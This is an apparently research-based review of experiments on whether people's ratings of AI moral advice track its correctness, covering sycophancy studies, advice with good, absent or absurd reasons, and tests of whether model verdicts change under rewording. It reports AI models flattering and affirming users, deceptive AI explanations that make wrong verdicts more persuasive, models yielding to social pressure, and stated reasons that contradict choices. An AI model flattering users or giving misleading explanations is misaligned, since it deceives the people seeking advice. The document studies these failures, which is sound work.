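### How close this comes to a test of tracking

The experiments with imagined disputes meet most of the requirements for testing whether ratings track correctness. The researchers varied the soundness of the advice, kept its style roughly constant, and used a standard of correctness that came from people other than the raters. If the community was right about the four disputes, participants rated the wrong verdict higher.

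That conclusion depends heavily on the four disputes. The researchers chose disputes on which GPT-4o and the community disagreed, and these may be more debatable than most posts on the forum. A participant who preferred the approving reply may have thought, after reading the story and the reply, that the community was too harsh. With only four disputes, one mistaken verdict would also matter a good deal.

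Even if the community was right every time, the experiments don't show that ratings fail to track correctness altogether. All four writers were in the wrong, so approval and error always went together. To separate them, a researcher would also need disputes in which the writer was in the right. These ratings are invented:

| | Writer in the right | Writer in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approving reply | 5.8 | 5.5 |
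| Disapproving reply | 4.9 | 5.1 |

When the approving reply is correct, these readers rate it 0.9 points higher than the other reply, and when it is wrong, they still rate it 0.4 points higher. They therefore add 0.65 points for approval and 0.25 for a correct verdict. Their ratings track correctness, but too weakly for them to prefer the right answer when it goes against them. The two experiments with imagined disputes cover only the last column, so they suggest that approval can outweigh correctness but don't show how much correctness counts.

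The live chat experiment included both participants who had behaved well and participants who had behaved badly, in unknown proportions. The researchers chose to ask about ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been right. One chatbot approved of participants and the other condemned them, whatever they had done. If half of the participants had behaved well, the two chatbots were correct equally often, and correctness doesn't explain the gap in their ratings. If most had behaved well, the approving chatbot was usually correct, which may explain some of its lead. A researcher could find out how many had behaved well by asking the other person in each dispute for their account and giving both accounts to independent judges.

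Because the experiments compared an adviser that approved with one that disapproved, they can't show whether people reward approval or punish criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The comparison also can't show whether an approving chatbot leaves people worse off than no advice would. People in a dispute may already feel in the right before they ask anyone.

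### Advice that pulls choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that received no advice. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 US adults, each of whom made ten decisions from a pool of 30. These included investing money, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. Eight of the 30 were moral or social, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger when the amount sent would double but might get lost on the way.

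For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without advice or talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots, both built on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The ordinary chatbot imitated products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

The researchers measured sycophancy as the share of a chatbot's considerations that supported the way the participant was already leaning. This share averaged 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot also tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

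To see whether this pushed people further in the direction they were leaning, the researchers compared the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. In the $3 task, for example, they compared the amounts sent by people who had leaned towards sending a lot and those who had leaned towards sending little. They expressed the gap in standard deviations so they could average it over all the tasks.

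| Advice | Gap between the final choices of the two sides |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, with each side moving roughly 0.1 standard deviations towards the other. The extra flattery removed nearly all of this effect but did not make the gap wider than it would have been without advice. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

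The gap can narrow without people making better choices. Someone who had meant to send the stranger all $3 and sent $2 after the chat has moved towards the other side, but not necessarily towards the right answer. Tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, provide better evidence. In those tasks, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its flattery.

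On 5-point scales, participants also rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level. These effects are tiny. By comparison, participants rated GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points.

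In the tasks with correct answers, the less flattering chatbot seems to have reduced errors more, though the difference was not always significant. So the chatbot that people rated more useful probably did help them more, as we would expect if ratings track the quality of advice. People's confidence was a worse guide to that quality, because the more sycophantic chatbot made them surer of their decisions than the ordinary one did.

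### What could reconcile the results

The two sets of ratings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different amounts of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that always disapproved of users' actions with one that endorsed them about as often as commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot typical of commercial models with one that flattered people more. Ratings could rise as a chatbot goes from condemning users to approving of them as much as commercial models do, then dip if it approves even more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best.

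The two typical chatbots match only approximately, because one group of researchers counted endorsements of users' actions and the other counted supporting considerations. Another difference is that each person in the live chat about disputes talked to only one chatbot, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to both versions over an hour. Excessive flattery may be easier to notice after talking to a chatbot that flatters less.

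Flattery is also more welcome when a person's self-image is at stake. Most people want to hear that they treated a friend well more than they want to hear that their forecast of a company's earnings was accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved. Moral subject matter alone doesn't seem to strengthen the effects, since their chatbot narrowed the gap about as much in the moral tasks as in the others. But none of the tasks asked participants whether they had already wronged someone.

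The disputes also involved another person with a grievance, and the act had already happened. Advice about a past act can offer little beyond a view on who was to blame and what to do about it. Someone still deciding can learn about the options even from an adviser who agrees with them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning, whereas approving replies in the disputes tended to leave out the other person's point of view.

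Nora's question could be of either kind. Before Daniel signs, she wants to know what to do, and a chatbot that favours silence may still mention the £60,000 he is about to borrow. After he has signed, found out and become angry with her, she wants to know whether she was wrong. If these explanations are right, her rating of the advice is better evidence of its quality in the first case than in the second. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could have people discuss a real dispute with chatbots that approve of the user to different degrees, and compare them with a group that doesn't use a chatbot.

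### Liking an adviser and learning from one

The Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in Computers in Human Behavior in 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

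People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

Cheng and colleagues had to instruct their chatbot to approve, whereas the default condition used a chatbot without that instruction. The results suggest that people who bring a personal problem to an ordinary chatbot already get something close to validation. Since people liked the default chatbot more than the one that challenged them, developers who train models on users' ratings risk reinforcing this tendency to validate.

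The results also show that ratings depend on how the question is worded. People preferred one chatbot but felt they had learned more from another, whereas a pure halo effect would have put the same chatbot ahead on every scale. Asking readers what they learned from a piece of moral advice might therefore indicate its quality better than asking how much they liked it.

Hall and Hart's experiment does not measure correctness because, as Lee points out, it recorded how much people felt they had learned and how fully they engaged, not whether they made better decisions. It also covered only a single conversation on a single kind of problem. A chatbot that challenges everyone will sometimes challenge people who were right, and they may feel they have learned something when it has only talked them out of a sound judgement.

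## Experiments that vary the reasons given

In the sycophancy experiments with imagined disputes, the arguments changed whenever the verdict did. A more direct test of whether people respond to reasoning keeps the verdict and style the same and changes only the reasons. Suppose two advisers both tell Nora to warn her brother about the will, one because he is about to borrow money he may not be able to repay, and the other because his name has six letters. Readers who judge the reasoning should rate the second adviser lower.

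These experiments usually measure both how people rate the advice and whether they follow it, that is, whether their own judgement moves towards it. The two can differ, since a person may call an adviser untrustworthy and still take the advice, or admire an argument and ignore it.

### Selling a laptop to an uncle

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments with adults in the UK, using everyday dilemmas in which self-interest conflicts with the interests of others. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants moved a slider to show what they thought the seller should do. The researchers scored each answer from −50 for the self-interested option to +50 for the altruistic one, here keeping the agreement.

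GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The altruistic advice appeals to trust and integrity. The self-interested advice lists uses for the extra $100 and predicts that the uncle will "likely understand". It never mentions that the seller has already agreed to his price.

The first experiment tested whether the source of the advice mattered. Each of 189 people read either only altruistic or only self-interested advice on six dilemmas. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read the self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points closer to self-interest, and the supposed source did not significantly change this. However, participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

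The verdict affected the ratings far more than the label did. Participants gave the altruistic advice an average of 78.9 out of 100 for quality and the self-interested advice 39.2. The same model wrote both in the same number of sentences, so style is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Some participants may have noticed that the self-interested advice ignored the agreement, while others may have marked down a verdict they disliked.

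### An adviser with a bad record

In the second experiment, 490 people gave their view of the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give useful advice to half of them, and the rest got useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

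Each participant then saw one of the passages GPT-4o had written for the first experiment, presented as AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma, and answered the dilemma again. This table shows how far their answers moved, calculated from the researchers' statistical model. Positive numbers are shifts towards the altruistic option.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After self-interested advice |
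|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The useless adviser was at least as persuasive as the useful one. Allowing for sampling error, the gap between the two columns could be about 15 points larger for the useless adviser or about 5 points smaller, so its bad record can't have reduced its influence much. The record did lower its ratings. On a scale from −50 to +50, participants' final ratings of quality were 0.6 for the useless AdviceAI and 30.5 for the useful one. The useless one's rating had risen from −33.4 earlier in the session, presumably because its last piece of advice was sensible.

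Self-interested advice moved people further than altruistic advice, although they gave lower ratings to an adviser who offered it. This is limited evidence that people's ratings of an adviser don't match how far they follow the advice, because they may have started near the altruistic end of the scale. Participants in the third experiment averaged about 25 on the same scale before reading any advice, so they could move 25 points toward altruism and 75 away from it. If participants in the second experiment started at a similar point, altruistic advice had much less room to move them.

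### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third experiment varied the reasons AdviceAI gave. All 663 participants talked to the useful version of AdviceAI and then saw it recommend the self-interested option. One group read the same reasons as before. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to match the length of the other texts. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200, and that aliens reward fair laptop sales by abducting the seller.

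| Reasons | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|
| Good | about 10 points towards self-interest |
| None | 6.9 points towards self-interest |
| Absurd | 6.9 points towards altruism |

The figure for good reasons is derived from the researchers' combined average for the first two groups, assuming the groups were equal in size. The 3-point advantage of good reasons over none was not statistically significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of advice were equally persuasive. The experiment was too small to establish that. Based on the variation in people's answers, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage is roughly −1 to +7 points, and 7 points is as large as the effect of the bare recommendation alone. A safer conclusion is that good reasons added less than most people would expect.

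The absurd reasons pushed people towards the opposite option. The researchers had not predicted this effect and advise caution about it. The evidence is much stronger for the difference between absurd reasons and no reasons, which was nearly 14 points.

By contrast, participants rated AdviceAI's trustworthiness and quality highest when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none and lowest when it gave absurd ones. Their stated willingness to follow its advice fell in the same order. The effect was largest on whether participants thought AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation with good reasons. The type of advice accounted for 28% of the variation in those answers, but only 3% of the variation in stated willingness to follow the advice.

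The ratings put all three kinds of advice in a sensible order, but only the absurd kind clearly differed from the rest in how much it persuaded readers. This is encouraging for the view that ratings track correctness, because the ratings fell when the reasons got worse, even though the verdict and length stayed the same. Readers evidently notice gross defects, and they may also notice differences in quality that don't affect how much the advice persuades them.

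But the gap between good reasons and none could reflect the presence of reasons rather than their soundness, since a reader who gave credit for any sensible-looking justification would produce the same three ratings. The "good" reasons were also questionable, because a seller who relied on them would be using a guess about how the uncle would feel to justify breaking an agreement.

### A harder dilemma

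Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, tested the effect of giving reasons in a case with much higher stakes, whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. The 1,269 participants saw advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either as a simple recommendation or with a short argument. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT and others believed it came from a human moral adviser. Adding an argument did not make participants accept the advice more readily, whoever they thought had given it.

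The human adviser's arguments made no more difference than ChatGPT's, so distrust of a machine's reasoning can't explain the result. The result fits the researchers' view that people take almost any advice as relief from a dilemma. They conclude that people need ethical as well as digital literacy to protect themselves.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the 2025 preprint of the same experiment, also considers participants' ratings of how plausible the advice was and how much authority the adviser had. These ratings are difficult to interpret because they may be rationalisations. Someone who accepts a recommendation to be done with the dilemma has a motive to call it plausible afterwards. In that case, the high rating results from following the advice and doesn't explain why the person followed it.

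In the bridge experiment, adding an argument also made the advice longer, a weakness that Landes and colleagues avoided. But if longer advice is more persuasive, the extra length should have favoured the advice with an argument, so it doesn't explain the lack of a difference.

### Reasons that are plausible but wrong

Advice that cites aliens would mislead few people. A harder test is a reason that sounds sensible but doesn't support the verdict. For example, an adviser might recommend the online sale because the uncle has paid nothing yet and therefore loses nothing. But he loses the chance to buy a $300 laptop for $200, and he may have stopped looking for another. A researcher could compare this advice with a version that gives an accurate reason for the same verdict, such as the online price being 50% higher. If readers rated the two versions equally, their ability to reject absurd advice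 would be little reason to trust their ratings of serious advice.

No published experiment appears to have planted subtle errors of this kind in moral advice. The closest one, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested judgments of fact. In it, 1,192 people in the United States each judged 20 news headlines or trivia statements. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI's verdict on it, and could then revise their rating. About half the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

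In this experiment, adding a misleading explanation made a wrong verdict more persuasive. The wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity. An explanation is invalid if it could be true while the verdict it supports is false. For example, one headline was that the news channel Newsmax planned to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump. The explanation was that Newsmax had hired Trump's former campaign manager, which it could have done without planning to expand. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. For true headlines that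 the AI called false, validity made no significant difference.

This suggests that readers can sometimes detect a flaw subtler than the claim that a laptop is sentient. But each headline had only one misleading explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines, some of which may have been easier to doubt. The trivia answer key also had at least one mistake. It counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange. If researchers can get a simple factual question wrong, they will need several independent checks on which moral arguments are flawed.

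Explanations changed beliefs about news headlines more clearly than good reasons changed judgements about the laptop dilemma. This may be because people reading a headline often have no facts of their own to check the explanation against, while people reading the dilemma know everything relevant before the advice arrives. This difference also suggests that false factual claims in moral advice, such as the claim that Nora's brother has a right to see the will, could be especially persuasive.

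### Admiring the adviser and keeping the money

People can also rate one adviser far above another without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, about 150 people discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, a similar number discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no advice.

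| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The differences in ratings, about 0.9 standard deviations, are far larger than GPT-4's lead over Appiah. These participants knew when they were talking to an AI, unlike readers in the blind comparisons, and they were comparing it with strangers who had no particular expertise. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. The AI was also much more likely to give facts about the charity and to justify its recommendations.

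None of the differences in donations was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither kind of advice changed behaviour, but the comparison between ChatGPT and no advice leaves this uncertain. ChatGPT's advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence of no effect.

The experiment varied the adviser and not the reasons, so it can't show that people ignored the AI's better justifications. The AI and human advisers mostly recommended the same thing. Among those who named an amount, the AI advisers suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. Two advisers who recommend the same donation should lead to similar donations, even if people admire one of them more. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, without a conversation, it gave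 the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it recommended far less, and it affirmed what the person was planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

The high ratings may therefore have come partly from advice that left people's plans alone. They may also reflect a halo effect, since ratings of the AI's rationality and trustworthiness correlated at 0.80 among the people it advised. The rationality questions asked what participants had *expected* of an algorithm's judgement, so some of the AI's lead could reflect a belief that computers are logical.

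People's ratings of advice are sometimes related to whether they follow it. In the doctoral dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), people decided a moral dilemma, read advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. Those who found the advice more helpful were more likely to change a decision. When an AI and a human gave opposite advice, people's choices also depended on which advice they found helpful, not on which adviser gave it. Finding advice helpful may lead people to follow it, or people who have changed their minds may give the advice credit. Either way, ratings of helpfulness seem to be more closely related to behaviour than ratings of an adviser's trustworthiness are.

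### Do people accept whatever seems good enough?

Landes and colleagues explain their results with a rule of thumb in which people check advice for obvious signs of trouble and, if they find none, give weight to the recommendation without working through the reasons. Many people treat code from a chatbot this way, looking it over just long enough to believe that it will probably run. The researchers regard using moral advice in this way as moral deference, and worry that people who rely on it won't develop their own moral understanding.

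The explanation fits all three experiments, since it accounts for why the absurd reasons failed, why the bare recommendation succeeded and why a bad record did no harm. If people scrutinize advice as little when they rate it as when they follow it, their ratings would also be a poor guide to its correctness. The ratings in the third experiment suggest that people scrutinize advice somewhat more when they rate it.

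Another possibility is that readers supplied the reasons themselves. The bare recommendation was to sell the laptop "for more money", which is the main reason for doing so, and the summary repeated both prices. Likewise, everyone who considers the bridge dilemma knows that five lives are more than one. Spelling out reasons that readers have already thought of adds little, even if they weigh reasons carefully. However, participants who saw the good reasons were more likely to say that the advice raised new considerations and made them rethink. But people are poor judges of what persuades them. Most participants in the third experiment, for example, said that AdviceAI had not affected their answer.

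The dilemmas may also have been too easy for reasons to matter. Most people already leaned towards the altruistic option, and a few sentences about the uses of $100 were unlikely to change a settled view. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In that experiment, 130 people in Japan saw arguments by ChatGPT against their own answers to two runaway-trolley dilemmas. About a third switched sides on each dilemma, and people were more likely to switch if they had felt unsure or found the case difficult. General trust in AI did not predict who switched. However, everyone saw an argument, so contradiction without reasons might have changed as many minds. Ease is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since few people would call the case in the bridge experiment easy.

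Another explanation is that people need only a good argument or a good adviser, not both. Landes and colleagues tested three of the four combinations.

| | With sensible reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser has given useful advice | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| Adviser has given useless advice | Persuasive | Not tested |

If a useless adviser also persuaded people without giving reasons, they would be accepting advice on very weak grounds. Otherwise, the results would look much more sensible, because people would be relying on an adviser's record when they had no reasons to assess, and on the reasons when the record was poor.

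Researchers could also look for moral understanding in Hills's sense by checking whether advice about the laptop affects people's answers to similar cases, such as whether to break an agreement to sell a bicycle to a neighbour. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that conversation can have this wider effect. In the study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Their judgements shifted towards the chatbot's approach, and much of the shift remained two weeks later.

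Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the chatbot's verdicts. But in another experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the conversations also influenced people's views on social and political policies, which is harder to explain by memory alone. Every participant heard arguments, so the effect of the reasons can't be separated from that of the verdicts. The conversations were also far longer than four sentences about a laptop, and reasons may need that length to have an effect.

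## Whether the advice survives irrelevant changes

Researchers can find some mistakes in moral advice without asking readers to rate it. They give a language model the same dilemma twice, changing something morally irrelevant the second time, and check whether the verdict changes.

### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose Nora asks an AI, "Should I tell my brother about the will?" and it advises her to keep quiet. If she had asked, "Should I keep the will from my brother?", it would have advised her to tell him. The facts are the same in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong. We can know this without knowing which one, so comparing answers to reworded questions can reveal errors even in dilemmas where competent judges disagree.

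When an irrelevant change reverses a model's verdict on a dilemma, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, just as when two advisers disagree. A model that reverses its verdict on 20% of dilemmas is therefore wrong at least 10% of the time. A consistent model can still be wrong every time. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), 14.3% of a model's verdicts changed with the order of the options before training and 6.6% did afterwards, but its moral judgement did not improve.

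Models also generate text partly at random, so they sometimes give contradictory advice in response to identically worded questions. Researchers have to measure how often this happens before they can attribute a contradiction to a change of wording.

### Yes, no and should not

If your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Anyone who answers no to one question should answer yes to the other, but language models tend to answer no to both. The example comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a 404 Media article about Cheung, Maier and Lieder's 2025 paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The paper compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. On everyday disputes adapted from Reddit,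 the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

The models also had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did. When the altruistic option was to carry on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average. When it required action, they chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Many philosophers think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, which can justify some preference for inaction, but it gives no obvious reason to help others more often when helping requires no change.

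A model may answer "no" because of its moral judgement, a preference for the word "no", or a preference for whichever option comes last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others whether it opposed the action. If a model is consistent, its rates of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 100%. Huang's figures imply that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, they added up to about 9% when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", and about 51% when "no" came first.

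GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, had almost no bias on this test. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning. With these labels, Luna leaned towards whichever answer affirmed the proposal, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias. Reversing the question alone would not have revealed this.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that older models often reversed their answer about whom a driverless car should spare when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". When the scenario posed no dilemma, though, the models were accurate under either set of labels.

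Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas by adding the word "not". In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal about what he should do. These are the results for eight American commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

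| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Verdict implied by most answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He should rob the store" | 40% | 60% | Don't rob it |
| "He should not rob the store" | 2% | 98% | Robbing it is acceptable |

Taken at face value, the models' answers usually rejected the robbery when the proposal was to commit it, but almost always accepted the robbery when the proposal was to refrain. Disagreeing with both proposals would be consistent if robbery were permissible but not required, but human coders who read 198 answers from across the study found only one that took this position.

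The table probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt didn't define what the models were agreeing with, so some may have answered "disagree" to express disapproval of robbery. The coders found that 39 of 102 answers that seemed to endorse an act did not actually endorse it. After correcting for such cases, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models endorsed the proposed act 34% of the time with "should" and 26% with "should not", averaged over all the dilemmas. That gap is much smaller than the table suggests, though reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

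A change of wording can also determine whether a model answers at all. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) retested a claim that OpenAI's reasoning models are more likely than GPT-4o to endorse sacrificing one person to save five. When the prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked, "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of 100 attempts, answered no in 17%, and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%. When the prompt described the situation instead, it answered yes every time. Most of the increase in yes answers therefore replaced refusals or unclear answers.

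GPT-4o also answered yes 99% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. This is less clearly a contradiction, because an act can be permissible without being what a person should do. The instability over time is harder to justify, since the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time nine days earlier.

### Retelling the story

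People who ask for advice also choose how to tell the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one AI rewrite 2,939 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" in several ways. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither, with the option to decline. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

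| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A new point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

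Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than asking again did. Retelling the story from another point of view, usually in the third person or without the forum's jargon, changed almost a quarter of the verdicts. If none of those retellings altered anything relevant, at least 12% of the answers were wrong. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the least stable. Edits to the posts changed 54% of them, compared with 9% of those that blamed the other party.

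The 55% figure should be read with more caution. Without a list of verdicts to choose from, the models wrote ordinary advice, and another AI sorted it into the five categories. Two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66% of a sample, so some of the changes are probably sorting errors. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the advice blamed the narrator. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9% when the models could answer freely, as they do for ordinary users. This fits their tendency to side with the narrator.

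In one post, a man tried to steer his girlfriend away from a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. He ended by asking if he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four then blamed him. His actions were the same in both versions, though his certainty in the second may be a sign that he was being overbearing.

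Emotional details from an unrelated event can also affect verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about, for example, a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before a dilemma. The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories reduced its probability of choosing the moral option by more than 30% on average.

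Much of that drop may have come from the extra text. Neutral and pleasant stories also made Llama less likely to choose the moral option, and the largest difference between unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was only a little over 10%. GPT-4.1, the one large model in the study, was steadier. Unpleasant stories significantly affected its answers, compared with no story, in the clear cases but not in the hard dilemmas or in two other sets of everyday situations.

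Moral language can strengthen an existing bias. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two patients should receive medical care. Information about race changed GPT-5-mini's choice 61% of the time with neutral wording and 92% with moralised wording. Three other models showed smaller increases.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models, most of them fairly old, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. On moral questions, the models abandoned their original answer about 37% of the time, whether the claim pointed towards the answer in a standard test set or away from it. On factual questions, they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one (40% against 32%). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure. But the models' original moral answers matched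 the test set only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. If the test set's answers were unrelated to how the models judged the moral questions, the models would change their answers about equally often in either direction, however well they handled pressure.

### Reasons that don't match the choice

A model can also contradict itself within a single answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a broken promise. AI judges sorted the stated reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. In the judges' ratings, 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. The models' reasons stayed at nearly the same stage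 whatever the dilemma, so readers could not tell from the high-minded language how well a model had understood a case.

Overall, the models' reasons and choices were fairly closely related (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly cited universal principles while choosing actions that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages, such as following rules or meeting social expectations. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason at length.

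This evidence depends on being able to assign a stage to an action, which is doubtful. Kohlberg's stages describe why someone makes a choice, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. Respect for human dignity may lead one person to keep a promise and another to break it.

Elkins and Chun's coders found a plainer contradiction in 26 of the 198 answers (13%), where the reasons supported the opposite of the stated decision. Four small models that anyone can download produced 21 of these, and the rate among the commercial models was about 4%. All the models had to state their decision before giving reasons, which may have caused some of the contradictions.

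### What one reader can see

A careful reader could notice that an answer's reasons don't support its verdict, but nobody can tell from a single answer that the verdict depends on the question's wording. Nora sees a well-written case for keeping quiet, and nothing in it shows that a differently worded question would have produced an equally well-written case for telling Daniel. She may not be able to tell from the tone either. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, changing the point of view changed many of the models' verdicts, yet made their explanations more confident on average.

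In the blind comparisons with Appiah, too, readers saw only one AI answer to one version of each letter, so their ratings couldn't reflect what the AI would have said if the letter-writer had told the story differently.

Few studies have measured both consistency and ratings on the same texts. Cheung and colleagues tested only the models' advice, and Maier told PsyPost that the advice's influence on people was still an open question. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), human annotators blindly rated responses from models given the same odds described as gains or as losses. This study comes closer to measuring both, but it concerns high-stakes decisions under risk in general, not moral advice.

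Researchers could run the missing experiment with dilemmas on which a model reverses its verdict. They would match the two answers for style and show each to a different group of readers. If both answers scored about 5.5 out of 7, readers would be rating at least one wrong answer highly in every pair. If one scored much lower, readers might be recognising the mistake, or they might dislike that verdict.

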